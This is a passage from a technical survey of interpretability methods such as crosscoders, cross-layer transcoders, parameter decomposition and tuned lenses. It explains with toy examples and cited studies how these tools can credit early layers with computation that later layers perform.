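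Now let one crosscoder feature $z$ equal $y$, which an acausal encoder can achieve by copying layer 1. Suppose all 16 inputs are equally common. Each layer-0 neuron is active on a quarter of them, $z$ is active on a quarter, and the two are active together on an eighth. The least-squares decoder, with a bias, therefore gives each layer-0 neuron the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_j, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{1/8 - 1/16}{3/16} = \frac{1}{3}$$

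The bias is 1/6, so the decoder predicts 1/6 for each neuron when $z = 0$ and 1/2 when $z = 1$. These are the correct averages. For example, when both XORs are true, $n_1$ is active half the time.

The decoder vector for layer 0 has norm $\sqrt{4 \times (1/3)^2} = 2/3$, and the one for layer 1 has norm 1. Layer 0 has not combined the two pairs of bits at all, and its decoder weights reflect only the correlation between the conjunction and its ingredients. But on a plot of decoder norms, the conjunction would seem to build up gradually, two-thirds formed in layer 0 and complete in layer 1.

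The sparsity penalty barely helps. It changes the best weight to $(1 - \lambda)/3$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the norm at layer 0 falls only from 0.67 to 0.60. The share of variance explained is more informative than the norm, because $z$ accounts for only one ninth of the variance of each layer-0 neuron.

The result also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the crosscoder had four more features, one for each layer-0 neuron, they would reconstruct layer 0 perfectly, and the best weight for $z$ at layer 0 would be zero. The misleading weights appear when the dictionary is too small, or the sparsity penalty too strong, for the layer-0 neurons to have their own features.

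Running the network on the rebuilt activations would not reveal the error here. When $z = 1$, the four rebuilt neurons add up to 2, so the real layer 1 outputs 1. When $z = 0$, they add up to 2/3, so it outputs 0. Layer 1 gives the right answer for all 16 inputs because the crosscoder used the answer to rebuild layer 0. The proofs in *Interactions between crosscoder features* involve a similar comparison, between a real layer's output on the rebuilt activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. In the toy network the difference between the two is zero, so a small difference does not rule out leakage.

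A weakly causal crosscoder could make the same mistake. A feature that reads only layer 0 can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1)$ in its encoder. This equals $y$ on every input, and the least-squares weights for layer 0 are again 1/3. Training rewards the feature for doing layer 1's computation because the feature has to help reconstruct layer 1. Causality restricts only which layers a feature reads, so its encoder can still compute things that the network has not yet computed.

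### Where a feature writes and what drives it

Decoder norms are a poor guide in real language models too. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight points in the middle layers of four models, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and compared the layers a feature writes to with the layers that drive it.

For the first, they used the norm $N_{i,\ell}$ of feature $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. For the second, they set the activations of one layer to zero in the crosscoder's input and measured the average relative change in the feature's strength, $S_i^{\ell}$. They then divided the sum over layers by the largest value:

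$$c^{n}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell N_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell N_{i,\ell}}, \qquad c^{f}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell S_i^{\ell}}$$

They call $c^n$ norm coherence and $c^f$ functional coherence. Each ranges from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all eight layers count equally. In a standard crosscoder on the model Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. Each feature seemed to span nearly all the layers, but only about two drove it. The toy network behaves the same way. Its norm coherence is $(2/3 + 1)/1 = 1.67$ out of a possible 2, while its functional coherence is 1, because layer 1 alone drives the feature.

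This gap does not prove leakage, because neither measure accounts for the order of the layers. If an early layer drives a feature and the residual stream then preserves it, the decoder should have large norms at later layers. A feature is suspicious if it depends on a late layer but has large decoder norms at early ones. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the value of $S_i^{\ell}$ at each layer.

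Demou and colleagues, by contrast, regarded dependence on one or two layers as a failure, because crosscoders are supposed to find features that span layers. They traced it to a training objective that scores each layer separately, regardless of which layers a feature reads. Their remedy, the fmxcoder, builds every feature's weights from a shared set of patterns. During training, it also hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability but still requires the decoder to rebuild that layer.

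On Pythia-410M, the two changes together doubled functional coherence, but sharing the patterns alone did not. Across the four models, fmxcoders also had 25% to 50% lower rebuilding error than standard crosscoders. Features that drew on many layers tended to be more meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. Their norm coherences were much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so the exact figures may vary from run to run.

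However, this remedy makes it harder to tell when something was computed. When training hides an early layer, the crosscoder has to rebuild it from the other layers, including later ones, so it is deliberately trained to do smoothing. A feature that combines seven layers may summarise the run better, but its activity is weaker evidence of what any one of those layers had computed.

Crosscoders can also compare snapshots of a model taken during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them this way to track how features emerge. If the encoder combines all the snapshots, a feature's strength partly reflects what the model learned later, so a large decoder norm at an early snapshot does not establish that the model already had the feature.

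### Choosing weights with the whole run in view

Researchers can ask which of a network's weights mattered in a run, instead of describing its activations. VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes this approach. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

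VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U^l_c\, (V^l_c)^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of the incoming activation, $V^l_c$, and writes one direction, $U^l_c$. The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position.

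A separate network, the causal importance function, estimates which ones matter. It gives each subcomponent at each position a value $g$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that removing the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If $g = 1$, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g = 0$, the choice of $r$ can remove it, weaken it or keep it. Ideally, the output stays the same for every combination of $r$ values. Since nobody can test them all, training uses random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

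At each token position, the importance function receives the activations that enter all 24 matrices, from the first layer to the last. According to the paper's appendix, it also uses bidirectional attention, so it has access to later tokens. The function can do a lot of computation of its own, because it is an eight-layer transformer whose listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes.

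Access to the whole run is appropriate for a causal claim, but it means a subcomponent's importance depends on more than the upstream activations.

One subcomponent in the attention of layer 1 responds most strongly to the word "there". Bushnaq and colleagues found that it tends to be important when a verb such as "is" or "seems" follows. The activations at "there" are the same whatever comes next, because the model has not yet received the verb. The importance differs because attention at the verb uses information from "there". An automatic labelling system described this subcomponent as predicting such verbs. That may be true, but examples selected for high importance are poor evidence for it, since such verbs would tend to follow in those examples even if the subcomponent didn't predict them.

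Bushnaq and colleagues point out that causal importance is not a "local" measure, and they also use one that is. The subcomponent activation

$$a^l_c = \lVert U^l_c \rVert\, (V^l_c)^{\top} \varphi^l$$

depends only on $\varphi^l$, the activation entering the matrix. The two measures can differ widely. A subcomponent that works together with the "there" subcomponent is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only after words such as "it", "there" or "here".

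Later computation still affects the local measure indirectly, because training on the model's final output helped to determine $U$ and $V$. But VPD's subcomponents, together with a small remainder, add up to the network's real weights, so a subcomponent that is active at layer 1 carries out part of layer 1's real computation. A crosscoder's encoder isn't constrained this way and can compute something that layer 1 never did.

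### Six subcomponents for a princess

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues adjusted the importance values for this one prompt, keeping "her" likely while using as few subcomponents as possible.

One version of the search tested the values only by using them directly as masks, which switches off everything rated unimportant. This left six subcomponents in two groups. One group carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Another version also required the set to withstand random and adversarial ablations, which left 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

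| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Set of 6 | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random ablation | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With everything else switched off, the six subcomponents predicted "her" more confidently than the full model did. Bushnaq and colleagues treat such improvements as a further sign that an explanation is unfaithful. The prediction collapsed under adversarial ablation. They argue that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress pathways that would lead to other words. They blame the failure on searching without adversarial ablation, and do not attribute it to the importance function's access to later activations. The function supplied the starting values for this search, and the researchers excluded every subcomponent that it had rated at zero on this prompt.

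The six subcomponents help to produce the prediction "her". They match the strongest pathways in the larger set almost exactly, and when the researchers removed one of them from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This evidence does not show that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

Adversarial ablation also guards against a more extreme kind of false explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one made-up component for every training example, each of which only reproduces the model's output on that example. If an importance function picked the right component each time, the decomposition would match the model's outputs perfectly, though its components would have nothing to do with how the network works. They raise this as a problem of memorisation, but an importance function that reads the last layer could create the same problem by using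 the model's answer to choose a component that produces it. Adversarial ablation prevents this by requiring the output to stay the same whatever combination of the other components is active, which would fail here because the made-up components would interfere with one another.

However, the requirement can be too strict. Unused parts of a network often add a little random noise, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could change the answer by keeping only the parts whose noise pushes the output in one direction, even though the network was not using any of them. To prevent this, the researchers make the adversary use the same ablations across many examples when they evaluate the full decomposition. For a single prompt, they let it manipulate only subcomponents that were already important on that prompt.

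Their decomposition is also far from fully robust. The KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between its predictions and the model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the ablations people are likely to perform in practice.

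## Cross-layer transcoders: early features that take credit for later steps

The graph that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning from Dallas to Austin came from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads one layer but learns to help predict the outputs of later layers, so later computation can leak into the explanation of an earlier layer.

### From one layer to many

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is simpler than a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts one MLP's output from that MLP's input, using a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used PLTs to trace circuits through MLPs. Researchers can replace every MLP with a PLT and then trace how each feature influences later ones.

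Circuits built with PLTs tend to be long because each PLT, like a per-layer autoencoder, finds its own copy of a feature that persists across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. A CLT replaced the path with features at layer 1. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

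A CLT computes its feature strengths $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer. It predicts the MLP output at layer $m$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W^{\ell \to m}_{dec}\, a^{\ell}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later layer.

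The leak is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how training changes a feature. For the reconstruction error summed over all $L$ layers, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{MSE}}{\partial a^{\ell}} = 2\sum_{m=\ell}^{L} (W^{\ell \to m}_{dec})^{\top}(\hat{y}^{m} - y^{m})$$

For a PLT, only the term $m = \ell$ exists. In a CLT for a 36-layer model, a feature in the first layer receives corrections from 36 outputs, 35 of which the network computes later.

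This does no harm when several layers only strengthen the same feature. It becomes a problem when a feature leaves out an intermediate step, as with causal crosscoders. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in the Copenhagen example. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph showed none of this. They note that if the network does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

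### Two steps become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tested this on the XOR network from the previous section, which computes two XORs in layer 0 and combines them in layer 1. Lange and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, so they knew the true circuit. They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained PLTs for comparison.

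Both tools reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 read the results of layer 0 and was active only when both XORs were true, like the real neuron. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in layer 1. Its layer-0 features read the four input bits and wrote the final answer directly to layer 1's output.

In one of these CLTs, eight features remained in use and worked like a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true". The other four detected that an XOR was false and cancelled the matching outputs. Anyone who relied on this CLT would conclude that layer 1 computes nothing, but the network needs its layer-1 neuron to produce the answer.

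A simplified version shows how one step can do the work of two. If the bits are +1 or −1, the first layer-0 neuron is $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, and the other three follow the same pattern. Now take four features that read only the input bits, one for each choice of signs:

$$f_{\pm\pm} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each feature equals 1 on a different one of the four "true" inputs and 0 on the other 15. Their sum therefore equals the network's answer on every input, though no feature uses the result of an XOR.

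In an online discussion of the study, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The simplified shortcut would pass much of that test, because it matches the network whenever all the input values are between −1 and 1. It fails only outside that range. For example, when $a = 2$, $b = -1$, and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

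One of the study's authors replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, as two methods of multiplication do. This difference doesn't matter for predicting a model's behaviour, but it does for determining whether the model worked out an intermediate result or recalled the answer.

A shortcut is easy in the toy network because 32 features are more than enough for a lookup table of 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for a real language model, in which case a CLT might have to keep the intermediate steps.

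### Why training favours the shortcut

Training a CLT also minimises a sparsity penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues define as

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end (concatenated). If a feature writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

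$$\sqrt{w^2 + \dots + w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w$$

Writing to 16 layers therefore counts only four times as much as writing to one. The crosscoder penalty in the previous section adds up the lengths separately, which would give $16w$. Lange and colleagues argue that the smaller penalty encourages shortcuts, because extending an already active early feature to later layers adds less penalty than activating new features there.

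The tanh increases the discount further because it never exceeds 1. The table shows the penalty on one feature when $\lambda = 1$ and $c\,w\,a = 1$, first with the concatenated norm and then with separate norms summed inside the tanh.

| Layers written to | Concatenated norm | Separate norms | One new feature per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

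Lange and colleagues considered separate norms the most promising remedy in the near term, but had not tried it. Another reader tried it informally while training CLTs for the language model Qwen 3, and reported, without figures, that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers and made the constant $c$ harder to set. The table suggests that this is because, with the sum inside the tanh, a feature that writes to 16 layers still adds no more than 1 to the penalty, while a new feature in each of those layers would add 12.19 in total. A penalty outside the tanh might work better, and the same reader suggested penalising the decoder norms directly.

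### Where the active features are

If a CLT's early features account for computation that happens in later layers, the CLT should have many active features early on and few later. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer, and tuned both to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance does not simply reflect the network's activations.

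*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in CLTs trained on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Its method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token, whichever layers they are in, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Layer 16 had the most active features, 14.4 on average, and the middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct. A JumpReLU CLT, trained for comparison with a penalty for missing a target number of active features, also had the most active features at layer 16.

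So the heavy use of layer 0 in GPT-2 small is not a general rule, but two signs of the same incentive remained. Layer 3 of Qwen3-8B had 13.8 active features although its output was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how easily features can write to later layers. The last layer had only 0.9 active features, because earlier features already supplied part of the late outputs. Their scoring rule may add to the effect because it multiplies a feature's strength by its concatenated decoder norm, which favours features that write to many layers.

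Lange and colleagues also measured which layers are credited with a model's predictions. They made attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts (a figure caption gives 45), which included memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. For each layer, they computed the share of the positive contributions to the top prediction that came from features up to that layer. This share rose roughly linearly with depth when they used PLTs, but with a CLT, layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all the positive contributions.

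Some of this concentration would appear even in a faithful CLT, because the graph attributes everything a feature writes, at any layer, to the layer the feature reads from. If the later layers only maintain the feature, that attribution is correct. The two tools also came from different groups, so differences in training may have contributed to the concentration.

Early layers don't contribute the most in every CLT. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that in vision transformers, the layers just before a given layer contributed most to its reconstruction. This doesn't contradict the Gemma result, which measured the share of credit for a prediction rather than the contribution to a layer's reconstruction.

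More direct evidence comes from comparing features with the network's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined two public CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature of layer $\ell$, with decoder vectors $w^{\ell \to m}$, they computed the fraction of its squared decoder norm that goes to later layers:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{m > \ell} \lVert w^{\ell \to m} \rVert^2}{\sum_{m \ge \ell} \lVert w^{\ell \to m} \rVert^2}$$

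They then measured how closely each feature's encoder matched the most similar neuron in the layer it reads. In all eight layers they examined, features that wrote more to later layers matched their most similar neuron less closely, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Features without a close match generally sent more than 80% of their squared norm to later layers.

We would expect this finding if such features carry out computation that their own layer does not. But the features could instead represent combinations of several neurons, which a comparison with single neurons would miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the finding preliminary.

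### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The choice of tool can change the conclusion. Lange and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it correctly predicts "sell".

With PLTs, they found two groups of late features behind this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model recalls the particular verb from memory and uses its general knowledge of grammar to choose the tense.

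The CLT had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" feature connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which identified individual tokens or were active on every text. This looks like memorisation without any use of grammar.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with such lists and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers steered the model against these features, it wrote "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention moved the predictions towards forms like "publishing", so the effect did not depend on memorised text.

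These experiments show that the features can affect the verb form, but not that the model relied on them to recite the licence. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the grammatical step would be an artifact of the PLTs. When one reader objected that the CLT had simply missed a feature, Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss such features. However, a single example cannot show how often this happens.

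Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 judges which number is greater, and found a circuit that differed in some ways from the one earlier researchers had described with older methods. The correct circuit is not known, so we cannot tell from these differences which account is wrong.

### What reconstruction scores miss

The usual quality scores cannot settle the question either. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The rest passes through error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. In a pair of example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT scored 0.61 and the PLTs 0.37. But a transcoder that reconstructs everything through a shortcut has no errors, so the CLT for the XOR network would score a perfect 1 even though it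 leaves out half the circuit.

Perturbations are a better test. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the network and to the model of it that underlies their graphs, then compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This limits how much we can trust long-range connections in the graphs, though shortcuts may not be the only cause of the discrepancies. The researchers suspect that much of the error in the size of the effects comes from how their method handles normalisation.

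The lack of ground truth is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning, so researchers can check a tool's features against them. A one-layer transcoder with the same number of features left only 1% of the MLP's output unexplained, but the transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the closest true ones.

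This supports the suspicion that PLTs, too, can produce the right output from the wrong parts. A transcoder was still closer to the truth than a sparse autoencoder, which reached 0.465. Korznikov and colleagues did not test a CLT, but their model could be used to test whether a CLT skips known steps in natural language.

### Other proposed fixes

If the problem is that late layers have too few features of their own, one remedy is to require more. Lange and colleagues suggested penalising imbalances between layers, but warned that this could create spurious features in layers that do little. As a comparison for their own method, Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT that required exactly 10 active features in every layer. It left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% when the features could be distributed freely across layers. Its replacement score was also lower, at 0.577 compared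 with 0.617.

It therefore takes little to give every layer active features, at least in Qwen3-8B. But this may not make a CLT more faithful, because early features can still write to all later layers, and features active in a late layer need not correspond to what that layer computes.

Another proposal limits how far a feature can write, for example to its own layer and the next four. This would also save computation. A full CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices, one for every pair of layers a feature can connect, and the limited version needs 390. The limit would still allow the XOR shortcut, which spans only two layers, but Lange and colleagues expect it to prevent the worst cases, in which a feature skips many layers at once.

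They also suggested rewarding features that track the network's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried something similar on one-layer transcoders by initializing each feature with the weights of a real neuron instead of random values. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner. They have not reported a similar experiment on CLTs.

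### Unfaithful without any leakage

A transcoder can be unfaithful even if it has no access to later layers, whether as input or as a training target. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The network treats each input separately. On ordinary random data, where most inputs can be zero and the rest lie between −1 and 1, a transcoder found almost exactly these ReLU units.

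Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over, in 5% of the training data in one experiment. The transcoder now developed a feature for that point:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The ordinary features for the first three inputs changed so that they were no longer active on $p$. The network has no special treatment for $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

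Sparsity also explains this, because the correct description of $p$ needs three active features and the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that the effect's strength depended on the product of the sparsity pressure and the amount of repetition. Barez and colleagues list how training data influences CLT circuits as an open question, and repeated text such as software licences is a natural place to look for that influence.

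The two mechanisms respond differently to a small change in an input. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the memorised feature gives the right output at $p$. If the second input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become $(1, 0.9, 1)$. The memorised feature gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, because all three of its outputs depend on the same sum.

The Jacobian records exactly this. It is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$, each of which measures how much output $i$ changes when input $j$ does. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three inputs are

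$$J_{network} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{memorised} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore proposed Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a real model, but random vectors $v$ give an estimate that is correct on average:

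$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{T} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{MLP}\,v - J_{T}\,v \rVert^2$$

Here $J_T$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the toy model, this method removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents the result as very preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder could match the Jacobian by using barely active features with large weights, which affect the derivatives but do little else. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, and a good explanation should leave them out.

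Real transcoders are far from perfectly matching the MLPs they imitate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a PLT and its MLP. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. A PLT is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a CLT, even though later layers don't leak into the PLT's features.

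Jacobian matching could in principle detect the CLT's shortcut in the XOR network. When both XORs are true, the real layer-1 output changes one for one with each of the four neurons that feed it. The CLT's prediction for layer 1 doesn't depend on those neurons, so its derivatives with respect to them are zero. But the Jacobian-matching penalty would also apply whenever an early feature replaces the work of a later layer, including cases where the later layer only strengthens the feature. A CLT that matched every layer's Jacobian would again need separate features for each layer and lose much of its advantage over PLTs.

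## Lenses, probes and alignment maps trained on later outputs

Transcoders are trained on the outputs of MLPs. Other tools read only one layer's activations but are trained on something further downstream, such as the model's final prediction or the answer it writes. Later computation therefore enters mainly through the training target.

| Tool | What researchers fit | Training target |
|---|---|---|
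| Logit lens | nothing | none |
| Tuned lens | an affine map for each layer | the model's final probabilities for the next token |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | features for one layer | the same final probabilities, after the rebuilt activation has passed through the remaining layers |
| Answer or future-token probe | a small classifier | a later answer or token |
| Distributed alignment search | a rotation of one layer's activations | the output that a proposed algorithm predicts after an intervention |

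### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies only the model's last step, a normalisation (LN) and the matrix $W_U$ that turns a vector into a score for every token:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Using the logit lens amounts to treating everything the later layers would add as zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the last input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the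 average predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later layers' contributions may have an average far from zero, which the lens leaves out, and a model may represent the same thing differently at different layers. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$:

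$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training a tuned lens minimises the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues argue that this target does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, as training a probe on correct answers can. But what the model has learned includes the computation in its later layers, and the lens can learn that computation.

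A small example shows how. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for Dallas and one for Texas, and that after layer 5 its value is $(1, 0)$, meaning Dallas only. Layer 6 adds Texas whenever Dallas is present, so the final value is $(1, 1)$. At layer 5, the logit lens finds nothing for Texas. A tuned lens trained on the final output can learn

$$A_5 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

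and so predict Texas one layer early, because the matrix does layer 6's lookup. An affine map can't do everything that later layers do. It couldn't multiply two numbers, for instance. So if a tuned lens first gives the model's answer at layer 20, an affine map can finish the job from there, but the model may not have finished it yet.

Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks on the tuned lens. In the first, they searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output when the activation along them was replaced with its average, then made the same replacements in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second check, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the activation along the ten most important directions with values from a different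 text. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to change in similar ways. The similarity was greater at later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These checks are good evidence that the lens depends on information the model also uses, but they don't show that the model has already turned that information into a prediction. In the Dallas example, removing the Dallas direction would change the outputs of both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass.

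Some results suggest that the lens finds more than the model's eventual output. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrong examples, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer. The final outputs could not have supplied those correct answers, so the early layers must have contained useful information that later layers overrode, even if the lens helped turn that information into an answer.

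### Autoencoders trained on the model's output

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation, and may spend many of its features on details that make no difference to the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the output instead. Their method inserts the rebuilt activation into the model, runs the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compares the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ with the original $y$:

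$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ are the feature strengths and $\phi$ sets the sparsity penalty. The loss doesn't require the rebuilt activation to resemble the original.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end autoencoder preserved the model's predictions about as well as an ordinary one while using an average of 27.5 active features per token instead of 69.4. This suggests that many of the ordinary autoencoder's features contribute little to the output. But the end-to-end autoencoder reconstructed the activations of every later layer much less accurately, so the model reached a similar output through different intermediate activations. Its features also changed considerably when Braun and colleagues repeated the training with another random seed. Many different sets of features can apparently produce the same output, so matching the output cannot identify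 which features the network uses.

To keep the model closer to its original route, they added the reconstruction error at each later layer to the loss:

$$L_{down} = \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{k} - a^{k} \rVert^2$$

Here $a^k$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^k$ is the activation at that layer computed from the rebuilt activation, and $\beta$ is a weight. The new version needed 36.8 active features and preserved the predictions slightly better than either of the others. Its errors at later layers were close to those of the ordinary autoencoder, and its features were stable across seeds.

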